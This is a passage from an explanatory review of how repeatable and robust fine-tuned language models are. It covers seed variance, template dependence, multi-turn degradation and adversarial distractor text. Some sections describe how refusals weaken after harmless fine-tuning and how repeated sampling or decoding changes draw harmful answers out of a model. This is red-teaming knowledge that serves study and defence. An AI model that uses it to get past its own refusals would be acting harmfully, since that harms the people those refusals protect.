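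Hardware can also change results. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and found that scores on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics contest, differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. They averaged over several seeds on each cluster, but chance could still account for perhaps half of the larger gap.

### Refusals before and after fine-tuning

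Few experiments compare how much a model's behaviour varies before and after fine-tuning. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) did so in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on each of two harmless collections of general questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, from which safety-related examples had been removed. They trained for five passes over the data (epochs) and saved a checkpoint after each one. They repeated every run with five training seeds, which gave 100 checkpoints. Another 50 came from fine-tuning Llama on its own answers to the same questions.

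Fraser and colleagues tested the models on 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of refusals. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that a model fulfils, as judged by a separate model. Fine-tuning on the human-written answers raised this score substantially for both models and both datasets, although the data contained nothing harmful.

The size of the increase depended on chance. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly scored 0.73 with one training seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests. Sampling gives a score on that many requests a standard error of at most about 0.02, so the highest and lowest scores from five tests of a single model would typically be less than 0.05 apart. Some of the gap therefore probably came from training. Scores still differed between seeds at temperature 0, which removes deliberate sampling.

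Fraser and colleagues also tested each model five times at temperature 0.7, and the scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for base models. This is fairly direct evidence that fine-tuning can make behaviour less repeatable, but the change in the average score may explain part of the increase. Responses vary more from sample to sample when a model refuses a request 60 times in 100 than when it refuses 99 times in 100, so fine-tuning that weakens refusals would increase variation even if it had no other effect.

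Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmfulness of every fine-tuned Llama configuration but had no discernible effect on Mistral. Even for Llama, the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who had trained with only one seed might have reached the opposite conclusion.

The content of the training data seems to matter more than the mechanics of training. When Llama trained on its own answers, harmfulness ended only slightly above the base model's, and on the Dolly questions it fell at first. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o-mini became less harmful than its base model after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning alone.

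Larsen's study of four chat models includes no base models, but it measures the effect of temperature in more detail. Larsen ran each of 876 harmful requests five times at each temperature, changing only the seed, and labelled each response as refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose five responses did not all get the same label.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
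|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

More than half of the average increase in variation came between temperatures 0 and 0.3, so sampling at even a low temperature loses much of the stability of greedy decoding. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0% of responses, so lower stability did not mean lower average safety. Larsen suggests that full compliance may have been rarer at that temperature because the answers became less coherent.

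At temperature 0, most differences in wording did not change the decision. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same response all five times for only 17.6% of requests, but its label changed on 9.2%. Some of these changes were the judge's errors, since at least 9 of the 81 requests whose labels changed had five identical responses that the judge labelled inconsistently. The three-way labels also inflate the figures, because many changes are between refusal and partial help. Across all temperatures, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label, but only 11.4% did if partial help counts as refusal.

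For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen calculated how well a single response predicts the model's usual behaviour. One response matched the majority label of all 20 runs in 92.5% of cases. When the comparison used only the five runs at one temperature, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. A request that drew 11 refusals and 9 harmful answers would count as a refusal, so these figures don't measure safety.

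A user who wants a harmful answer needs only one of those nine. Of 3,504 combinations of model and request, 454 produced full compliance at least once in 20 runs, and Larsen estimated that for half of these a user would need about two tries or fewer on average. Many of these combinations probably involved requests for copyrighted text, which had by far the highest compliance rate in the detailed analysis of Llama. *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that refusal training tested at one decoding setting may not hold at others.

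### Repeated attempts at ordinary tasks

Larger and newer models are also inconsistent on ordinary tasks. Rabanser and colleagues applied the consistency score described earlier to 15 general models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted each task five times. The tasks were 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and the 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench that remained after 24 with known errors were removed.

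Outcome consistency was low for every model, even those run at temperature 0, without deliberate sampling. Agents tended to take the same types of action on each run but in a different order. An overall reliability score, which combines consistency with robustness and the accuracy of the model's stated confidence, improved only slightly over the 24 months, and hardly at all on GAIA.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task. Smaller models may also fail more tasks every time, which the score counts as consistency.

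Counting passes avoids that ambiguity. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. It passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time. Since it passed 19.3% of all runs, it must have passed the other 12 tasks in about two runs out of five on average. The instability was concentrated in a minority of tasks, and the median task's score barely changed.

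Sediqin and colleagues tested five models on a subset of 50 tasks and counted the tasks whose result changed between pass, partial credit and fail over five runs. The share ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Sonnet 4.6. But these estimates are unstable. In the earlier set of runs with the same settings, the result changed on only about 25% of Sonnet's 87 tasks. At that rate, a random selection of 50 would have contained about 13 such tasks, compared with the 23 found in the subset.

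The results were similar on Terminal-Bench, where models operate a computer through text commands. Of five models' 180 passes, 68 were on tasks that the same model failed at least once in five runs. For Claude Fable 5.1, this was true of 21 of 43 passes. Models tended to do worse when they repeated tasks they had passed, and on Agents' Last Exam they tended to do better when they repeated tasks they had failed, as expected when luck contributes to each result. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the average score did not show the instability.

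These studies of agents can't show whether fine-tuning made the models more or less reliable, because every model they tested had already been fine-tuned by its developer and they did not run the corresponding base models on the same tasks. They do measure how unreliable the finished products are, which is what a user needs to know.

### Training gains that shrink on repetition

Scores can vary so much between samples that a training method appears to work when it has done very little. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested small models that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across random seeds, which affected sampling during the test, not training. Scores varied most on AIME 2024, where one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points, and on another contest of only 40 questions.

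Most of the disputed gains came from applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that was already good at reasoning. Over ten seeds, this base model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Open-RS2, one of the fine-tuned versions, averaged 31.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points. The difference of 2.6 points is smaller than its standard error of 2.9. If the two models were equally good and a researcher ran each only once, the fine-tuned version would lead by nine points or more about one time in six.

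Sampling luck can't explain every inflated claim. The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10% to 15% on several benchmarks. According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, they generated 32 answers per question on AIME 2024. Averaging over that many answers removes most sampling noise, so the original comparison probably also differed in prompts, decoding settings or hardware.

Other gains held up under repeated testing. DeepScaleR, another version of the same base model, averaged 37.0% on AIME 2024, more than three standard errors above the base model's average, and also improved on the newer AIME 2025. Gains were clearer when the starting model was weaker. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 500-problem benchmark MATH500 from 64.3% to 79.4%. OpenThinker, a Qwen2.5 chat model given further supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, up from 12.3%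 before that training. Repeated testing therefore mainly undermines claims of small improvements on small benchmarks.

Larger benchmarks reduce the problem but don't remove it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), which Sediqin and colleagues cite, covers 60,000 attempts at coding tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified. Single-run scores varied by up to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers selected. A gain of two or three points, based on one run of each model, would therefore be weak evidence that the training had helped.

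Hochlehnert and colleagues tested released models, so their ten seeds measure variation from sampling but not from training. If AIME scores depend on the training seed as harmfulness did in the experiment by Fraser and colleagues, retraining DeepScaleR by the same method could produce a noticeably better or worse model.

### When fine-tuning makes outputs steadier

Fine-tuning can also reduce variation, and reinforcement learning should often do so on problems the model already solves some of the time. In the earlier calculation, training raised the success rate p on one problem from 0.6 to 0.92, which reduced the variance of a single attempt, p(1 − p), from 0.24 to less than 0.08.

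DeepScaleR's results fit this account. In a separate comparison on AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DeepScaleR's pass@1 was 9.0 points higher than the base model's, but its pass@10 was only 0.2 points higher. The two models solved about the same number of problems when given ten tries at each, but DeepScaleR was more likely to solve them on any one try.

Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) found a much larger change in *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review*. They fine-tuned three small code models to write short security reports in a fixed format, ending with a verdict on whether a function was safe or vulnerable. They then sampled five reports from each model for each of 355 test cases, at a temperature of 0.8.

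| Model | pass@1 before | pass@5 before | pass@1 after | pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 16.7% | 58.9% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 31.6% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 96.1% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 24.0% | 70.7% | 37.5% | 89.3% |

After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the same outcome on all five attempts in every case. But the prompt already stated the correct verdict and the evidence for it, so the model only had to write up a known answer in the required format. With greedy decoding, the original model produced a recognisable verdict in only 150 of the 355 cases, and 148 of those were correct. Fine-tuning therefore made the model's reporting consistent, but the experiment does not show whether it would do the same for finding vulnerabilities.

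Fine-tuning did not make all three models consistent. The fine-tuned StarCoder2-7B produced a correct report at least once in five tries for 89.3% of cases, but only 37.5% of its single attempts succeeded. The base model apparently affects how much fine-tuning reduces variation, even when the task and training data are the same.

### What majority voting can repair

A user who can't retrain a model can still draw several answers and keep the most common one. This makes the model's answers more consistent, but it makes them more accurate only when the correct answer is more likely than any single wrong one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right with probability 0.6. The majority of five independent answers is right with probability 0.68, and the majority of 25 with probability 0.85. If the model is right with probability 0.4, those probabilities fall to 0.32 and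 0.15.

Voting helps model A from the earlier example, which has a 0.6 chance of success on every task. It doesn't help model B, which also scores 60% but whose results never vary. In the experiment by Akhond and colleagues, the fine-tuned Qwen model gave no verdict on 12 cases in any of the five samples. These cases came from six functions whose prompts exceeded the model's input limit, and extra samples would not have supplied the missing text.

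Voting at each step can be much more effective than voting on finished answers. In the 20-step task with 98% accuracy per step, taking the majority of three complete attempts raises the success rate from 67% to about 74%, if each attempt either passes or fails and the majority result counts. Taking the majority of three at every step uses the same number of samples but raises accuracy to 99.9% per step and about 98% for the whole task. Voting at each step requires independent errors and results that a program can compare.

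Many outputs are hard to compare. Yagubyan found that fewer than 5% of agents' final replies matched word for word, even when the agents had called the same tools in the same order. A program can count identical numbers or multiple-choice letters, but for an essay or a plan, someone has to decide which answers are equivalent. Voting on an action must also happen before the agent takes it, because the agent can't issue a refund five times and keep the most common outcome.

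For refusals, a system could generate five responses internally and release an answer only if at least three comply. If the model complies with a harmful request 10% of the time, this lowers the rate to 0.9%, and the chance that someone who asks ten times gets an answer falls from 65% to 8%. If the model complies 60% of the time, this would raise the rate to 68%.

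## Does a fine-tuned capability survive a change of wording or format?

Real users phrase the same request in many ways, but fine-tuning data is usually more uniform. Its examples often share a template, meaning the fixed text around each question, such as an instruction, labels for the answer options and a final "Answer:". A model trained on them might learn the task in general, or only how to do it in that template. Paraphrase tests on finished models, such as those by Rabanser and colleagues, can't distinguish these outcomes. An experiment has to control the training template to do that.

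### Format specialisation

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, gave an early account of the problem, which they call format specialisation. They fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a pretrained model with 13 billion parameters, on RTE, a dataset of sentence pairs, to answer "True" if one sentence followed from the other and "False" if it did not. They then gave it unrelated tasks, with one worked example in each prompt. After 300 training steps, the model answered "True" or "False" to 90% of general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. After 500 steps, it gave one of those answers more than 99% of the time when asked to translate English into German. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 17.6% to 0.15%, but raised it from 46% to 73% on CB, a dataset that shares RTE's format.

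The model learned the format before it learned the task. Wang and colleagues shuffled the RTE labels so that the examples taught the model only to answer with one of two words. They then compared the changes that the real and shuffled data would make to the model's weights. At the start of training, the two sets of changes pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity near 1). After 400 steps, the similarity was about 0.2.

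The proposed remedy, ProMoT, puts the format into a removable soft prompt, a short series of numerical inputs placed before the text. It first trains the soft prompt while the model's own weights stay fixed, then freezes the prompt and fine-tunes the model with it attached. The user removes the prompt for tasks in other formats. With the prompt removed, accuracy on TriviaQA was 17.6%, the same as before training. Accuracy on RTE was 92.8%, compared with 92.1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

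A model can therefore learn RTE without losing its other skills. But ProMoT produces a different model, so its success doesn't prove that the ordinary fine-tuned model still had those skills. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) suggests that format specialisation may leave deeper knowledge intact. It distinguishes format specialisation from over-fitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely to do well on new ones from the same domain.

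These losses were on other tasks, but users of a fine-tuned model will more often want to know whether the trained skill itself depends on the template. Later experiments give conflicting results. *SATQuest* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on logic puzzles in mathematical notation. The model hardly improved on equivalent puzzles told as stories or written in DIMACS, a machine-readable format, and its reasoning about DIMACS inputs became long-winded and flawed.

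In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025), by contrast, small models fine-tuned with one prompt to classify film reviews stayed accurate with two other prompts. One replaced the labels "positive" and "negative" with "good" and "bad", a change that had sharply lowered accuracy before fine-tuning. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for models fine-tuned with a single template to produce random numbers from a stated distribution. For all 12 models, the fine-tuned versions did better under their worst wording than the base model did under its best.

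The results may differ because a new representation is probably a harder test than new wording. A film review stays the same under all three prompts, but a model has to interpret a DIMACS file before it can reason about the puzzle. The distinction isn't clear-cut, though, since one of the random-number prompts gave the distribution's parameters as JSON and the gains survived.

In controlled experiments in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), models learned to transform strings of letters from prompts that followed a template with two transformation symbols. When one symbol was missing, the models relied on patterns from training, such as the usual length of an answer. Deleting a symbol arguably changes the task as well as the format, so this is only suggestive evidence about rewording.

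### Misreading, wrong form or unused skill

A model may score lower under a new prompt for at least three reasons. Suppose the prompt is "What is 15% of 80? Reply with a number only." If the model answers 68, it has probably misinterpreted the question and taken 15% off. If it answers "The answer is twelve", the result is right but the format is wrong. If it answers 14, it seems to have interpreted the question and format correctly but miscalculated the percentage.

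Relaxed scoring, which accepts a correct answer in any clear form, can show whether a model is giving correct answers in a format that a strict scorer rejects. Suppose a strict scorer accepts 80 of 100 answers under the training template and 50 under a new one. If a relaxed scorer accepts 80 and 78, the answer format explains nearly the whole drop. If it accepts 80 and 52, most of the drop must come from the model misreading the request or failing to apply the skill. To tell which, the tester can ask the model to restate the request, or check whether its wrong answers correctly answer a different question. The relaxed scorer has to mark the answers under both templates, since using it for only one would distort the comparison.

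Even a lenient reader can't recover an answer that the model never wrote. When Wang and colleagues asked the model trained on RTE to summarise a news report, it replied "True". An evaluator can instead give the model a list of candidate answers and check which one it assigns the highest probability. *InstructReplay* (2026) reports that fine-tuning three chat models on short factual answers lowered scores mainly on benchmarks that required a written answer. One model, when asked for a letter in lower case urging a friend to vote, wrote a single sentence with a capital letter. Scores fell far less on MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored by probability, but MMLU also covers different material, so the scoring method may not explain the whole difference.

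Sadrieh (2026) makes a cleaner comparison in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* by scoring models on the same test tasks both when they rank candidate answers and when they write their own. The gap between the best and worst templates was smaller with ranking for all four models. Ranking may show that a model still favours the right answer, but Sadrieh treats written answers as the main measure because a deployed model doesn't receive a list of candidates.

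A change in format can also alter how the model works out its answer. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) examines reasoning models fine-tuned on examples that contain no reasoning. After this training, Qwen3-8B wrote valid reasoning for only 60% of problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and its accuracy fell to 80%. The effect depended heavily on how the training examples marked the missing reasoning. Olmo-3-7B reasoned validly 80% of the time if the examples contained an empty reasoning block, but only 45% if they left out the block's tags. If a model gets a problem wrong because it has stopped reasoning, relaxed scoring will not raise its score.

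### Training on many prompts

If training on one template makes a skill depend on that template, training on many should reduce the dependence. *PAFT* (Wei, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the pretrained model Llama-3-8B, using multiple-choice questions from HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues), PIQA (everyday physical knowledge), Winogrande (working out which of two words fits a sentence) and two levels of RACE (reading comprehension).

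In preliminary tests with more than 450 prompts, Wei and colleagues found large differences between prompts both before and after ordinary fine-tuning. In one example, two prompts that differed by a single word scored 86% and 67%. For the main experiment, ten language models wrote prompts for each task, some after seeing human-written examples and some without. A random split gave 400 prompts for training and 50 for testing. Training then proceeds as follows:

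1. Draw a prompt at random from the 400.
2. Use it for K consecutive training steps, filling in new questions each time.
3. Draw another prompt and repeat until the model has gone through the data T times.

The default settings are K = 4 and T = 3. The comparison models also made three passes over 20,000 examples, so PAFT used more varied prompts but no more questions. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five datasets and the average standard deviation across the 50 test prompts.

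| Fine-tuning prompt | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.2% | 8.4 points |
| One human-written prompt | 81.9% | 4.8 points |
| The most accurate training prompt | 80.3% | 3.6 points |
| Many prompts (PAFT) | 87.6% | 1.6 points |

If accuracy across prompts follows a bell curve, two prompts picked at random would differ by about 5 points on average after training on the human-written prompt, and by less than 2 after PAFT. Training on the single best prompt found by search worked less well than training on varied prompts, as PAFT does. Wei and colleagues found that about ten good prompts were usually enough for most of the gain.

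Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the spread on all five datasets in Wei and colleagues' results, although they present it as a threat to prompt robustness. This may be partly because fine-tuning taught the model to answer in a usable form. The base model averaged 45% on Winogrande, where guessing between the two options would give 50%, so many of its answers were probably not a clear A or B. Training on one prompt appears to have tied the skill only partly to that prompt.

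The test prompts were also similar to the training prompts. They came from the same ten language models, and three of the roughly 40 that Wei and colleagues print also appear in the printed training lists. One RACE test prompt asks only for a description of the article's setting, which isn't the task. The PAFT row also combines results from different values of K, but this hardly matters, since fixing K at 4 gives 87.5% and 1.3 points. The experiment is good evidence of robustness to similar prompts, but weaker evidence of robustness to the prompts real users write.

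Sadrieh ran a harder test, using tasks that were absent from training and had their own templates. The four Llama and Qwen models had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and no previous instruction training. Training on several templates generally gave higher accuracy than training on one, but the gap between the best and worst test templates was still 34% to 57% of the average score, depending on the model. The multi-template runs also took several times as many training steps, which may explain part of their advantage, although Sadrieh saw no gain from longer training in early trials.

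On three of the four models, mixing templates at random within each batch of examples worked at least as well as PAFT's schedule, which uses one prompt at a time. Choosing a good template in advance would not solve the problem, because on average 54% of the variation on individual questions came from templates that helped with some questions and hurt with others.

Sadrieh traces part of the difficulty to the training process. When several wordings of one example appeared together, at least two pushed 57% of the weights in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in opposite directions. Two methods of resolving these conflicts roughly halved the variation on individual questions in the two smallest models, but not in the 8-billion-parameter ones, which Sadrieh had trained with small add-on adapters. More consistent answers were not always better, and on one question a model treated this way gave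 the same wrong answer under every template.

### When the training format limits what the model learns

Experiments like PAFT change the prompt after training a model. A 2024 chess experiment instead tested whether the training format affects how well a model learns. The researcher fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general chat model, to choose the next move in a game, and tested each copy in its training format. One format listed all the moves so far in a single message, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nc3". The other presented the game as alternating user and model messages, with one move in each. The test positions came from random points in several thousand games.

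Before fine-tuning, the rate of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to just over 25%, even among prompts that nearly always produced something resembling a chess move. Adding a few sample moves or repeating the instruction could change the rate considerably. Fine-tuning removed most of the differences caused by wording, but copies trained on games split into alternating messages still made more illegal moves than copies trained on games in a single message. The single-message copies also mostly chose the same move as one another, while the alternating-message copies did not.

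The researcher counted illegal moves separately from outputs that could never be moves, such as commentary, so badly formed answers can't explain the gap. The model may have failed to reconstruct the position from the separate messages, or it may have reconstructed the position but not applied the skill it showed in the other format, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

Readers objected that more training examples, a different learning rate or a more powerful fine-tuning method might have closed the gap. The training moves were the best of several candidates, so the weaker format might also have supplied weaker examples. GPT-3.5 had probably seen huge numbers of games in standard notation during its original training, which would make chess an unusual case. One reader argued that the title was too general for evidence from one model and one game, and the researcher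 narrowed it to GPT-3.5's chess abilities. The experiment still shows that one disappointing fine-tuning run doesn't establish the limit of what a model can learn, because another layout of the same information may work better.

The same researcher later tried a simpler task, fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 256 tweets labelled as positive or negative. The prompt asked for an "evaluation" without saying what kind, so the model had to infer the task from the labels. There were four ways of encoding them:

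| Positive tweet | Negative tweet | Ever followed an instruction to reverse its answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Positive | Negative | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | No |
| Horizontal | Vertical | No |

All four versions learned to label new tweets and could also label them in French. But when the prompt asked for the opposite of the usual evaluation, only the models trained with the two natural encodings ever succeeded. Ordinary test questions had not revealed this difference. This may be because a model can connect "Positive" with what it already knows about opposites, whereas "Horizontal" is an arbitrary label for a cheerful tweet.

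The researcher had serious doubts about this work too. The dataset was small and artificially uniform, and a more varied one might remove the effect. An attempt to extend the idea to a harder task had gone poorly, and five months of work had not produced a method for finding good formats. The researcher also expected the theory behind the experiment to prove deeply flawed. The results, from three training runs per encoding, suggest that labels can affect how flexibly a model uses a skill, but do not show how common or large such effects are.

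### Safety and the training template

Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, and an earlier experiment showed that the prompt template affects how much they weaken. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K with several templates and tested each resulting model with every template. One template contained only the markers of a user's turn. Another added a safety prompt telling the model to be helpful, respectful and safe. They then gave the models 400 plainly worded harmful requests and counted the responses that GPT-4 rated as maximally harmful.

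| Training template | Test template | Maths accuracy | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Plain | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| No fine-tuning | Safety prompt | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Plain | Plain | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Safety prompt | Safety prompt | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Safety prompt | Plain | 31.6% | 6.8% |
| Plain | Safety prompt | 30.0% | 1.1% |

Using the safety prompt in both training and testing gave the worst result in the table. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to answer whatever followed that prompt, because only maths problems had followed it in training. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend training without the safety prompt and adding it afterwards, which kept most of the gain in maths. The same approach lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 27.0% to 4.5%. But using different templates for training and testing did not always help. Training with the plain template and testing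 with Alpaca, a common instruction template, gave a rate of 20.5%, nearly double the 11.0% when the plain template was used for both.

Adding safety examples to the training data protected mainly against similar requests. When the data included 2,483 harmful requests with safe replies, harmful responses to the 400 direct requests fell to 2.5% or less for models tested with the template used in their training. The model trained and tested with the safety prompt still complied with 12% of another set of requests, which began like maths problems and ended with a harmful demand, compared with 4% when the safety prompt appeared only in testing.

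The trained maths skill could depend on the template too. A model trained with a text-only version of the Alpaca template scored 34% when tested with it. Under a minimal text template it scored only 6%, which was worse than the 15% the original model scored before fine-tuning. Lyu and colleagues counted only exact matches, so some answers marked wrong may have been correct but in an unexpected form. The models are all from 2023, and the percentages may not apply to current ones. The results still show that a safety test under one template can't replace a test under the template that users will meet.

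### The same request over several turns

A user can also spread a request over several messages, as in the experiment by Laban and colleagues described earlier. The tasks included programming, database queries and arithmetic. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long it will take him to have 60. The simulated user first asked only how long it would be before the boy was ready, then gave the other facts one message at a time.

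Average performance was 39% lower than when models received the whole instruction at once, and every model did worse. Breaking up the instruction also changed its wording, so Laban and colleagues tested the models with all the pieces in one message, as a bullet list. Models then kept 95% of their original performance. Rewording therefore explains little of the drop, although it hurt the smaller models somewhat more. Answer format is also an unlikely explanation, because a separate model extracted the answer from each reply before scoring.

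The models often failed to apply a skill when the facts were spread over several messages, even though they could apply it when the same facts came in one. They tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and then build on it when new facts contradicted it. In another test, the user's last message restated the whole request. This raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, still well below the 90.9% it achieved when given the request as a bullet list with no earlier conversation. The earlier exchange must have interfered, since the last message contained all the necessary information.

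Two turns were enough to cause the problem, and lowering the temperature did little to prevent it. With both the model and the simulated user at temperature 0, good and bad runs of the same conversation still differed by about 30 points. Translation was an exception, probably because a model can translate each new sentence without revising the earlier ones. For other tasks, Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation with all their requirements in one message.

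The simulated conversations were artificial, but in some ways they were easier than real ones, because the user always supplied every necessary fact eventually and a conversation counted as a success if any attempt was correct. Newer models had improved only modestly by February 2026. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team found a 33% drop for models from GPT-5 onward, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

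Laban and colleagues did not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) suggest in *Found in Conversation* that ordinary chat training contributes to the damage by rewarding immediate replies, and they show that further fine-tuning can largely repair it. They first trained five chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to ask for missing information instead of guessing. They then trained one copy of each model to match, at the end of a conversation, the token probabilities of another copy that had received the full bullet list.

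On arithmetic problems spread over several turns, the trained models reached 92% to 100% of the original models' single-message performance. They learned from their own final answers, which supports the view that they already had the skill but failed to show it in these conversations. However, Chen and colleagues built the training and test conversations by the same procedure, and the models needed some further training to recover most of their performance on database queries and software commands. The improvement may therefore depend partly on the format of the training conversations.

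## What happens when the prompt is chosen to make the model fail?

Most of the changes in wording and format described so far could arise by chance. An adversary instead searches for the change that does the most damage.

Let ℓ(x, δ) be the probability of a wrong answer to request x after change δ, let D be the set of allowed changes, and let P(δ) be the chance that each change turns up in ordinary use. Then

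expected loss = Σ P(δ) ℓ(x, δ), summed over all δ in D

worst-case loss = max ℓ(x, δ), taken over all δ in D

Suppose D contains 1,000 equally likely sentences that someone might add to a maths problem. The model fails 1% of the time with 999 of them and 98% of the time with the last. The expected loss is 0.011 and the worst-case loss is 0.98. A tester who tries 100 of the sentences at random has a one in ten chance of including the bad one, while an adversary who can try all 1,000 is nearly certain to find it.

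The result depends on the set D and on the search budget. Adding more changes to D can raise the worst-case loss but never lower it, and a limited search may miss the worst change. A search that finds no successful attack therefore doesn't rule out one that a larger budget or a larger D might reveal.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) added distracting material to standard benchmarks and showed that the drop in score depends on both the type of distractor and the benchmark. On MultihopRAG, which requires combining facts from several documents, random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.0 to 81.0, while distractors that resembled relevant material lowered it to 33.0. On the mathematics contest AIME 2025, random documents lowered the score from 87.7 to 81.3, and distractors that resembled relevant material lowered it to 83.2.

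*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) turns the worst case into a label for single problems. It takes problems that a model always solves in their original form and groups rewrites into families, such as rephrasing, typos and added distractions. It then computes

largest drop = max (a₀ − aᵩ), taken over all families φ

where a₀ is accuracy on the original problem and aᵩ is accuracy on the rewrites in family φ. A largest drop of 0.10 or less counts as robust, and one of 0.25 or more as fragile. Because aᵩ is an average over a family, a single disastrous rewrite may barely affect it.

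Reporting the worst of several noisy estimates can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.95 in each of seven families and the tester makes ten attempts per family. There is a 47% chance that at least one family will score below 0.9. A tester can correct for this by retesting the worst family with fresh samples and reporting only the second result.

### Irrelevant text in mathematics problems

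Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for sentences that cause wrong answers when added to any maths problem. Their main target was DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, but they searched on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper chat model:

1. They took 1,618 problems that V3 had solved. Another model added text to each problem and revised it up to 20 times, which led V3 to a wrong answer on 574 of them.
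2. They gave those 574 altered problems to R1, which got 114 wrong.
3. They checked the successful alterations by hand and found that only about 60% of the problems still had their original meaning.
4. They selected three sentences that did not depend on the problem. One advised saving at least 20% of one's earnings, one remarked that cats sleep for most of their lives, and one asked whether the answer could be around 175.

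They then added these sentences to 225 problems and tested R1 and a Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's outputs. The table gives each error rate as a multiple of the rate without the added text.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Saving advice | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Suggested answer | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The last row corresponds to a rise from 1.50% to 4.50% for R1, and to a rate of 8.00% for the distilled model. But a problem counts as failed if any of the three sentences produced an error, which gives the attack three tries. If R1 had a 1.50% chance of error on each try and the sentences had no effect, three independent tries would still produce at least one error on 4.4% of problems.

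The single-sentence rows are therefore better evidence. The cat sentence had no measurable effect on R1, although the paper's abstract describes it as more than doubling the chance of a wrong answer. The suggested answer did double R1's error rate, but the rate was so low to begin with that this amounts to about 20 extra errors in 1,350 answers (225 problems, six runs each). The suggested answer is also a misleading hint, so it is less clearly irrelevant than a fact about cats.

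Newer models handle some disruptions well and others badly. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted superfluous steps into a model's written reasoning, which changed accuracy by no more than one point for Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, all of which scored at least 98%. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy in its thinking mode by 14.7 points, the largest drop among the leading systems tested, although the model was about as accurate on clean prompts in this mode as in its standard one.

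*DAGGER* (2026) added distracting details to Bengali maths problems. The most harmful details gave quantities for people or things related to the subject of the question. Reasoning models were more robust than standard models, losing 14.2 to 19.9 points, but they used about five times as many tokens per problem. One small standard model, Qwen 2.5 3B, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one benchmark.

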